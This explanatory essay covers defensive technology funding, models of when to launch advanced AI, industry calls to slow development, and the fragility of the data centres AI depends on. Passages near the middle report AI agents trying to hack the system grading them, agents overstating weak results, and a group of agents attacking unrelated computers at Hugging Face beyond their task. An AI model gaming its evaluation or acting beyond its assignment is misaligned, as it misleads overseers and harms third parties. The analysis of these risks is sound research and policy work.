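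Sandberg, who tells both stories, thinks people can sometimes do better. Physicists could foresee that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. People can also foresee the danger of an experiment designed to make a virus spread more easily. Prediction is easier, too, when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. It is much harder when a technology has many uses, so a sewage monitor is easier to judge than the general AI model inside it.

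A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption now in use, so cryptographers have been designing replacements before anyone can build one. They need to start early because a spy can copy encrypted files today and read them later. According to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, if a secret must last x years and replacing the old encryption takes y years, the work has to start at least x + y years before the quantum computer arrives. For example, if medical records must stay private for ten years and the replacement takes eight, the work has to start at least 18 years ahead.

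Even a purely defensive technology can increase the danger. If one nuclear power builds a good missile shield, its rival may fear that the shielded country could now strike first and survive the retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether a technology should be called defensive only if it works solely when people are defending themselves. Few technologies would pass that test, and a tool that finds flaws in software would fail it because it also works for attackers.

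Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on foreseeing a technology's effects and being able to change its timing. They conclude that both are "sometimes viable". This supports choosing a few clear cases, which would be much easier than sorting all research into good and bad.

### Side effects and markets

Work on useful applications might also speed up AI in general, leaving less time to prepare for its dangers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that some tools, such as those for negotiation, have little to do with making AI more capable. A successful tool of this kind might attract investment to the industry, but it might also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. They expect the overall effect to be very small.

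They concede that tools for automating research could have a larger effect. In those cases they would compare the benefit of having the tool sooner with the benefit of the extra preparation time without it. Suppose a tool lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, and each extra month of preparation lowers it by a tenth of a point. The tool is then worth having if it brings advanced AI forward by less than five months. Nobody knows the real numbers. The comparison is hardest for automated safety research, since an AI that can run experiments to make models safer can probably also run experiments to make them more powerful.

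Others might object that companies will build valuable tools anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt agree that this limits what outsiders can achieve. If a charity builds a product that a company was about to launch, it may only replace the company's work. Rapid progress can also make a tool useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. But markets may take a year or two to fill a gap, and the danger could come during that time. They advise choosing tools that the market rewards poorly, and work that AI will be slow to take over, such as experiments that have to wait for cells to grow.

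This advice suits disease surveillance, which companies have little incentive to fund. It suits software security less well because large companies pay to protect themselves, though volunteers who maintain free software still need help. Funders who want to change the order of inventions will therefore usually achieve more by supporting public health agencies and volunteers than by supporting businesses that are already buying AI.

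### Who controls the tools?

A monitoring system that looks for hidden weapons could help a small group take power by looking for its political opponents instead. A commitment tool, which carries out a promise automatically so that its owner can't back out, could enforce a treaty by penalising any country that broke it. It could also make threats more believable, such as a threat to attack a neighbour that refused to give up territory. If the tool worked, other governments would want one too.

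Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt raise these dangers themselves, and add that people might use such tools to make permanent choices before they are wise enough to choose well. They suggest, among other things, helping institutions responsible for democratic oversight adopt AI, so that the people who check on governments also have good tools. That could help where those institutions are still independent, but a government that has already captured them would control their tools too.

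Buterin proposes building limits into the technology. One example is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A laboratory could use one to prove that an order contained no genetic sequence from a list of dangerous viruses, without showing anyone the order. People would still have to decide who writes the list, and the method can't detect a danger that nobody has thought to include.

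### Does defence have to win everywhere?

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They argue that if governments regulated AI lightly and relied on better defences, powerful AI would eventually reach many people, including terrorists whom threats of retaliation would not deter. Defenders would then need a working defence against every weapon capable of mass destruction.

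Barnett and Scher call this a very strong requirement and doubt that defenders could meet it, especially against biological weapons. They also argue that defensive technology would have to keep up with new weapons. If AI systems themselves pursued harmful goals, a world with good defences against criminals might still be unsafe.

Barnett and Scher's argument is strong against relying on defence alone, but much weaker as a reason not to build defences, and they accept that defensive acceleration may avoid some of the risks. They suggest making it more workable by controlling the supply of dangerous materials, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA. AI could also do some of the monitoring, with its operators wiping its memory to protect people's privacy. These measures would probably need more government than Buterin would like.

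Buterin now partly agrees with his critics. He was most convinced by their objection that superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build good defences. In 2025 he responded with two ways to gain time. The milder one is legal liability, which would make people pay for harm done with their AI. He would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give every company a reason to secure its computers.

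If that were not enough, he would support having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Large AI computers would contain a chip that needed weekly approval from three international bodies, and if any one of the bodies refused, all the computers would stop. He sees both measures as temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer now may run on a laptop in five years. Defensive technology would have to be ready by then.

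### What people have paid for so far

The clearest results are in computer security. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest, ending in August 2025, for AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The prizes totalled $29.5 million, including $4 million for the winning team. In the final, the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and correctly fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152.

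The contest combined several of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's methods. The planted flaws gave developers a clear measure of success, and the prizes paid for engineering that companies might not have done so soon. The organisers rewarded teams for fixing flaws as well as finding them, which matters because volunteers are struggling to keep up with the flaws that AI finds. The teams agreed to publish their systems so that anyone could use them for defence, but attackers can study them too.

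In 2016, the US government's standards agency, NIST, started looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers. It published its first three standards in August 2024. This took eight years even though the danger was well understood and there was little organised opposition. Organisations around the world still have to replace their old encryption.

In 2017, DARPA's Safe Genes programme awarded $65 million to seven teams working on ways to control or reverse gene editing. Among other things, researchers developed molecules that switch off CRISPR. The programme began well before today's AI models, so it supports protective research in general more than the use of AI for it.

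Governments have also funded protective AI directly. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme started in 2024 to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a job such as balancing a power grid. Such guarantees would be a safety technology as Sandbrink and colleagues define the term, because they would change how the risky system itself works.

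AI companies have mostly given defenders early access to their models, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. In October 2025 OpenAI also promised that the foundation that controls it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The two causes share that money, so the total doesn't show how much will go to protection.

Private investors have also taken an interest. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, has created a programme for defensive acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours. But Buterin points out that many protective projects have no obvious way to make money, particularly if they publish their work for anyone to use. Balvi, a fund he supports, has given grants to such projects, and some of its grantees have built businesses.

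He has also tried to improve how donors choose. One earlier method gave extra money to projects with many small donors, but this favoured popular projects, and background software that other projects depended on got little. People are also bad at judging the total value of something. In one study, they offered about $80 to save birds, whether 2,000 or 200,000. In Buterin's latest method, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then estimate the answers to the comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the models that best match the jurors' own answers get the most weight.

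## Is it safer to build advanced AI sooner or later?

Advanced AI might protect people from pandemics and wars, but it might also cause a catastrophe. Building it sooner would reduce the number of years humanity faces its other dangers without AI's help, but would also give researchers less time to make it safe.

A short formula captures both sides. Suppose someone launches advanced AI T years from now. Let r be the background risk, meaning the yearly hazard rate from all causes other than advanced AI, and let q(T) be the chance that a launch after T years causes an existential catastrophe. Then

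survival = e^(−rT) × (1 − q(T))

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. To see whether another year helps, take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, −rT + ln(1 − q). Each extra year subtracts r from this sum and adds roughly the fall in q divided by (1 − q). Waiting therefore raises the chance of survival as long as

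yearly fall in q > r × (1 − q)

The table shows how fast the danger from AI has to fall to justify another year's wait. The background risks are illustrative.

| Background risk per year | Fall needed if q is 10% | Fall needed if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.9 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

When AI is more dangerous, a smaller fall in its risk is enough to justify waiting, because people have less to gain from surviving until its launch. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists experts' guesses of the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction, from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Roman Yampolskiy). Yet with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the fall needed to justify a year's delay is never more than 0.1 percentage points, whichever guess is right. The choice of timing therefore depends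 more on how quickly safety work reduces the danger than on how great the danger is now.

The formula assumes that AI that goes well removes all background risk at once. If it removed only half, because governments were slow to use its solutions or kept threatening one another, a year's delay would add half as much risk and the figures in the table would halve. The formula also assumes that researchers use the delay to make AI safer. If they don't, q stays the same and each year of delay only adds risk.

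The background risk is higher if it includes collapse as well as extinction, because a war is more likely to wreck a civilisation than to kill everyone. That strengthens the case for building advanced AI sooner, but q then has to include any collapse that AI might cause.

### How much danger does waiting add?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) tries to quantify the arguments for building advanced AI sooner and later. It gives a rough guess of 50% for the chance that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have caused an existential catastrophe. Another guess is that each year of work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would lower this chance by about one percentage point, so the problem would take around 50 years to solve.

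The paper takes its estimates of background risk from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He put it at about 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and the same for all other natural dangers combined. Together these state risks come to roughly 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the yearly gain from alignment work. The paper concludes that if humanity faced no other threats, it could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without adding much danger.

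The risks from other new technologies strengthen the case for building advanced AI sooner. Ord gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen dangers another 1 in 30, and other dangers from human activity 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8%, close to the 10% he gave AI.

The order in which the risks arrive can then make a large difference. Suppose AI comes first, carries a 10% risk and, if it goes well, removes the other dangers. Humanity's chance of survival is then 90%. If humanity faces the other 8% risk first and AI afterwards, the chance is about 82%. Launching AI later would be safer only if the extra time cut the risk from AI below 1.7%.

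But people could delay AI a year at a time instead of either launching it now or waiting until every other danger has passed. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is only about 0.09% a year, so waiting would easily be justified if the risk from AI fell by one percentage point a year. If the whole 8% were concentrated in a single decade, the background risk would be about 0.9% a year, and a 10% risk from AI would have to fall by 0.8 points a year to justify waiting. One point a year would still be enough, but only just.

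The weakest number is the one-point fall in risk each year. The paper offers it as a rough guess, and assumes that progress stays steady because more researchers will make up for the problems getting harder. But the last few points may take much longer than the first few. If the risk instead fell by 2% of its current level each year, it would still drop by a point in the first year, but by only 0.2 points a year once it reached 10%.

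Computers would keep getting cheaper during a long wait, so small groups with no safety staff might become able to build AI that only a few rich companies can afford to build today. The paper calls this a hardware overhang and says it would probably make AI more dangerous. q could then rise during a delay, even while alignment researchers were making progress.

### Should people deal with AI first?

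Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of the research on existential risk, argues that solving the risk from AI first would help with other existential risks. A safe superintelligence might help to prevent nuclear war, whereas preventing nuclear war wouldn't make a superintelligent AI safe.

Suppose advanced AI arrives in 20 years and carries a 10% risk to humanity's survival, and that the background risk is 0.1% a year until then. Humanity's chance of survival would be about 88%. Removing all the background risk would raise it to 90%, while removing the risk from AI would raise it to 98%.

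Tallinn's argument is a reason to work on AI safety before other things, not to build AI sooner. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that other dangers can also make AI riskier without killing anyone. A society suffering badly from climate change may be desperate enough to accept a risky technology. Countries at war are unlikely to agree on limits for AI, so keeping the peace may be part of making AI safe.

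### When should someone stop waiting?

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) derives the same break-even rule and uses it to find the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile. He assumes a constant background risk r, and a risk from AI that falls by a fixed fraction λ of its current level each year. The yearly fall in q is then λq. Setting this equal to r × (1 − q) gives

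q = r / (r + λ)

In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1% a year and the risk from launching advanced AI falls by 10% a year, so humanity should launch once the AI risk is down to about 1%. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble.

There is also a limit to how long a delay can be and still improve the chance of survival. Launching today gives a survival chance of 1 − q, and waiting T years gives at most e^(−rT), even if the AI becomes perfectly safe. For an AI with a 10% risk today, the limit is therefore about 105 years when the background risk is 0.1% a year, and about 10 years when it is 1%.

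If the background risk never drops below some minimum above zero, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so in Binder's model it should launch advanced AI at some point, however dangerous the AI is. That conclusion doesn't hold if people can make themselves safe by other means, as they can in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation by growing richer.

Binder also warns that governments and companies may care more about their own survival than humanity's. For example, a government that fears nuclear attack might see a background risk of 1% a year. With the same rate of safety progress, it would launch advanced AI at a risk of about 9%.

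This can make it dangerous to publish safety research. Suppose the government's AI carries a 12% risk of catastrophe and won't get any safer without outside help, so the government leaves it switched off. Researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk to 5%. The government launches, and everyone faces a 5% risk that further work could have reduced to 1%. Keeping the technique secret can also be dangerous, because a government reckless enough to launch at 12% would do so without the safety improvement.

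### What if only people alive today count?

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might find ways to save most of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases the case for haste on these deaths. He compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment, and a more skilful surgeon may become available later.

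He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, rather than never, then lengthens the average life if

(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

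People can also choose to launch later, so Bostrom calculates how long they should wait while AI becomes safer. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. They depend on how dangerous AI is at the start and on the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
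|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little and people keep dying in the meantime. When it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. The longest waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, and when AI starts out very dangerous.

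Bostrom's waits are short because he counts ordinary deaths as the harm of delay. An average of 40 years left to live means a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the background risk in Binder's example. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19% under Bostrom's formula and about 1% under Binder's. Reducing the risk from 19% to 1% at that rate takes roughly 28 years.

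Much of this gap comes from a disagreement about ethics. However many people die ordinary deaths, new generations replace them, but extinction would also prevent all later generations. Bostrom leaves those generations out of the paper and says an analysis that included them would have to weigh other important factors. In 2003 he argued that, if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk.

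People alive today also have different interests. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, would favour an earlier date.

Bostrom's case for haste is weaker if people can live longer without superintelligence. He calculates that if ordinary medicine cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would cause no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would now. He mentions specialised AI as one possible source of such a breakthrough but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Hassabis's hope of curing diseases with narrow tools like AlphaFold is therefore also a reason to be patient about superintelligence.

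### Is abundance worth the risk?

Growiec and Prettner ask instead whether a planner acting for humanity would develop advanced AI at all. In their best case, an AI that shares human goals runs a fully automated economy, which grows about 20–30% a year, the historical growth rate of computing power. In their worst cases, the AI takes over and people die out, at once or later.

They find that the planner would spend heavily on safety even if extinction were unlikely. If the risk couldn't be reduced to zero, the planner would often prefer not to build the AI.

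This result depends on whether there is a limit to how much better life can get. If unlimited wealth could make life at most 10% better, a chance of extinction above about 9% would outweigh the benefit. Without a limit, a large enough benefit can outweigh any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner say that their preference for not building AI can be overturned only if there is no limit, and that even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

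Bostrom reaches a more hopeful answer mainly because he expects AI to give people centuries of extra life. Extra money brings less satisfaction the more a person already has, but an extra year of life at 200 may be worth nearly as much as one at 40. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends in large part on whether we should expect AI to defeat ageing.

Growiec and Prettner also cite interviews in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10–25%. The risk that Growiec and Prettner analyse leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they think the total risk is higher.

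### The best time to pause

A year of safety work may achieve more once advanced AI exists. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess how advanced AI will behave. When a company has built it but not yet released it widely, researchers can test the system itself and perhaps use it to help with their work.

Bostrom expects rapid progress in the first weeks or months of that period, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems. In many of his examples, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach this stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full release.

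He also argues against fixing the length of the pause in advance. In one version of his model, nobody knows at the start whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a risk of 80% has an 80% chance of failing it. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

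Tests like these can expose a terrible system, but passing them doesn't show that a system is safe enough. If systems don't improve between tests, one with an 80% risk would pass three in a row less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk about 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk about 73% of the time. A company that launched after three passes could easily be taking a 20% risk of catastrophe.

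Moving quickly and pausing later also requires that someone be able to pause. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new laws and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that whichever company is now in the lead is a few months ahead. A pause of a year or two would need an agreement between companies or governments.

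Such agreements can go wrong in several ways. Work may move to countries with weaker rules, or into secret military projects. Governments may build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep using it after the pause ends. A temporary ban may become permanent. If people pause too early and learn little, they may refuse to pause again when a pause would be more useful. Bostrom therefore doesn't treat his results as support for any particular policy.

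### Can AI speed up its own safety research?

If AI could do much of the safety research, the choice between sooner and later would become easier, because a short wait would remove most of the risk. In Bostrom's table, if researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, an AI with a starting risk of 50% is launched after 9.4 years at a risk of 19%. If AI helped them remove 90% each year, the wait would fall to 1.7 years and the risk at launch to 1%.

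But the gain could disappear if AI sped up work on more powerful models even more than it sped up safety research. Suppose work on models becomes ten times faster and safety research only three times faster. A dangerous system that was a year away would then arrive in about five weeks. Safety researchers would need four months to do what they could previously have done in that year, so they would finish less than a third of it before the system arrived.

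Safety research may be the harder of the two to automate because its results are hard to score. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested presented weak results as important, and an AI that did the same in safety research could make a dangerous system look safe.

Some parts of the work do have clear targets. An AI could search for requests that make another model misbehave, or run thousands of versions of an experiment a person has designed. But an AI told to raise a safety score might raise it without making anything safer. This is already a practical problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tried to hack into the system grading them.

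Better models give researchers something worth studying, even if the models don't do the research themselves. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023, when people first proposed it, would have made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes today's models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

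By the break-even rule, a reduction like that would be well worth the delay. If a delay halved the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, it would lower humanity's overall risk as long as it lasted less than about 54 years with a background risk of 0.1% a year, or about five years with one of 1%. The halving is an illustration, as Amodei gives no figure. But a two-year pause would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk from AI only slightly.

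### Why AI developers called for a slower pace

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, less than two years after *Machines of Loving Grace*. He still expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he has become convinced that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

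Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, and the attack did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says less serious incidents have happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

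The two companies had already interrupted some of their work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. As in Bostrom's model, the companies responded to evidence rather than following a fixed timetable, although some of that evidence came from attacks on real organisations.

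Amodei proposes three steps:

- Each leading AI company gives independent evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as how the finished models behave.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to find ways of checking that everyone keeps to them.

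Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and said that pacing had been a major topic inside the company for weeks, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow. He said companies could still withhold new abilities from the public.

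Musk's version resembles the late pause that Bostrom recommends, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. Holding back a release protects people only if the company can control the system in its own laboratory.

### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Letting each company decide for itself can work when the company knows about the danger and would suffer most of the harm, but it works less well when a failure harms others, as OpenAI's did, or when a careful company expects to lose customers to a careless one.

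President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This implies that who builds superintelligence first matters more than when it is built. If a rival would use it to dominate everyone else, coming second could be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. But winning doesn't help a country that loses control of its AI, so a country with a long enough lead would still do better to use some of that time on safety.

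Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This would lengthen the American lead and give companies more time for precautions, but the restrictions also make his third step harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep American control of the technology.

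Governments have since taken small steps in the direction he proposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomes an agreement between the US and China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. He also says that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading technology companies signed in September, recommends measures similar to independent evaluators.

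The November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to stop AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither possible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

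In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but finds this reasoning incomplete. Amodei's first reason counts against one country or company pausing alone, but not against a pause that includes every country able to build advanced AI. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause. He also objects that Amodei says AI can be made safe but doesn't explain why, or how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't.

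The break-even rule supports the distinction between the two kinds of pause. If one company stops while its rivals continue, advanced AI arrives at almost the same time, perhaps from a less careful developer. A pause by everyone does increase T, and it is worthwhile if it makes AI safer quickly enough.

To know whether it does, people outside the companies need to see how the work is going. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have given evaluators some access, but less than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk reports would stop a company that wanted to mislead the public, since it could follow the letter of the law and still leave out what matters.

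## What if the infrastructure AI runs on fails?

Even a safe and very capable model can help in a crisis only while computers are running it, unless it has already found the answer (step 5).

Suppose a doctor in Kenya asks one of the largest models about a fever she doesn't recognise. Her question may travel by undersea cable to a data centre on another continent, where specialised chips run the model from fast memory beside them. The chips need electricity and cooling, and staff have to replace parts that break. If any of these is missing, the doctor gets no answer.

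### What one answer needs

One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). TSMC's share of the market for making chips that other companies design, including simpler chips, rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Samsung, its nearest rival, had 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026.

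TSMC's rivals can also make very advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both released chips of the newest generation before TSMC did. But the report also describes a shortage of factories able to make advanced chips, so rivals could not quickly replace TSMC's output. Taiwan could not make AI computers alone either. According to Haver Analytics, the island relies on South Korea for memory and on other countries for chip designs and manufacturing tools. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

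Memory is already scarce. Three companies make about 90% of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer, and AI data centres are likely to take about 70% of this year's supply, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that some prices have risen tenfold in a year, new factories will not open until 2028, and the South Korean maker SK Hynix has sold its DRAM through 2029. TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* reports that the company expects the shortage to last through 2030, partly because new plants take so long to build. As a seller, SK Hynix has reasons to predict high demand, and Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) warns that companies may eventually build too many factories. For now, though, there is little spare memory if an earthquake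 or a war stops production at one of the three companies.

Electricity comes from many more suppliers, but a data centre needs a lot of it in one place. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. PJM runs the grid that serves northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres. Its December 2025 auction to secure power supplies for 2027–28 fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its target, with data centres causing most of the growth in demand. The shortfall leaves less power in reserve for a heatwave or a broken power station, though it doesn't mean there will be blackouts.

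When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for a few minutes until its diesel generators start. Cooling has to keep working as well. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on CME, one of the world's largest financial exchanges, for more than ten hours.

Even highly automated systems also need people to repair them. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took some companies days.

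The table gives rough times for a typical data centre.

| What stops | How soon the data centre is in trouble | Where the supply comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes | Equipment on site, and at some sites local water |
| Network connections | At once, for users with no other route | Many cables, though some countries depend on one or two |
| Electricity from the grid | A day or two, when the diesel runs out | The regional grid |
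| Staff | Days to weeks | Local specialists |
| Spare parts | Weeks to months | Many makers, but a large transformer can take two years or more to arrive |
| New chips and memory | Years | One company for most advanced chips, three for most memory |

A data centre can go longest without the supplies that come from the fewest companies, such as chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the data centre would have lost about 9% of its chips a year, and three-quarters would still have worked after three years. The real loss is smaller, because a restart clears some faults.

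### Two ways to lose a cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers to other companies. One of its busiest groups of data centres, in northern Virginia, failed on the night of 19 October 2025. The trouble lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 pm to 2:20 pm the next day, Pacific time, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Slack and Snapchat were among the services that stopped working properly.

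The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order (InfoQ, 2025). AWS software updates the list of addresses that other programs use to find DynamoDB, one of its databases. Two copies of this software were running at once. One replaced a new list with an old one, and the other then deleted the old list, which left no addresses. Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

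The database was working again within three hours, but other AWS systems that depended on it had fallen so far behind that they took nearly 12 more hours to recover. AWS's summary doesn't fully explain the delay. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*, the technology site The Register blamed the departure of engineers who knew the systems well. Nobody outside AWS can easily check that claim.

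Physical damage takes much longer to repair. Around the start of March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026).

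AWS divides each region into zones with separate buildings and power, so that one can take over when another fails. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in any week. If they fail independently, two will fail in the same week only about once in 65 years. But an enemy can attack two zones at once. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, so the standard backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

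Customers with copies of their work in another part of the world could carry on. Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War* reported that AWS had 39 regions at the time and urged customers in the Middle East to consider moving their work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that connections between systems don't guarantee that a failure will spread. A local problem spreads when the connections pass it on and the barriers meant to contain it also fail.

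### Which crises would AI survive?

A pandemic leaves buildings, cables and power stations intact. During COVID-19 the internet kept working despite carrying far more traffic than usual, partly because essential staff took unusual precautions. In New York, for example, some of the people who control the state's electricity grid lived at work for weeks. AI would probably have kept running throughout the pandemic.

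A much deadlier virus could cut off the power AI runs on. If power workers were dying in large numbers, many of the others might refuse to leave home. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) lists a global pandemic as one possible cause of a worldwide loss of infrastructure. AI is therefore more dependable in ordinary pandemics than in the rare ones that could bring down a civilisation.

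A war over Taiwan would stop the supply of most new AI chips. China might not have to attack the factories, because gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity and the island can store only about 11 days' supply. Data centres elsewhere would keep running on the chips they already had. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of rapid growth in AI research depends partly on computing power growing 2.5-fold each year, which it would no longer do. Better software could still get more out of the same chips.

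The shortage would soon affect who could use AI. Armies would want more AI, and a government might take computing power from vaccine research to supply them. If the war spread to South Korea, the supply of memory chips would collapse too. The strikes in the Gulf suggest that the countries at war would target each other's data centres.

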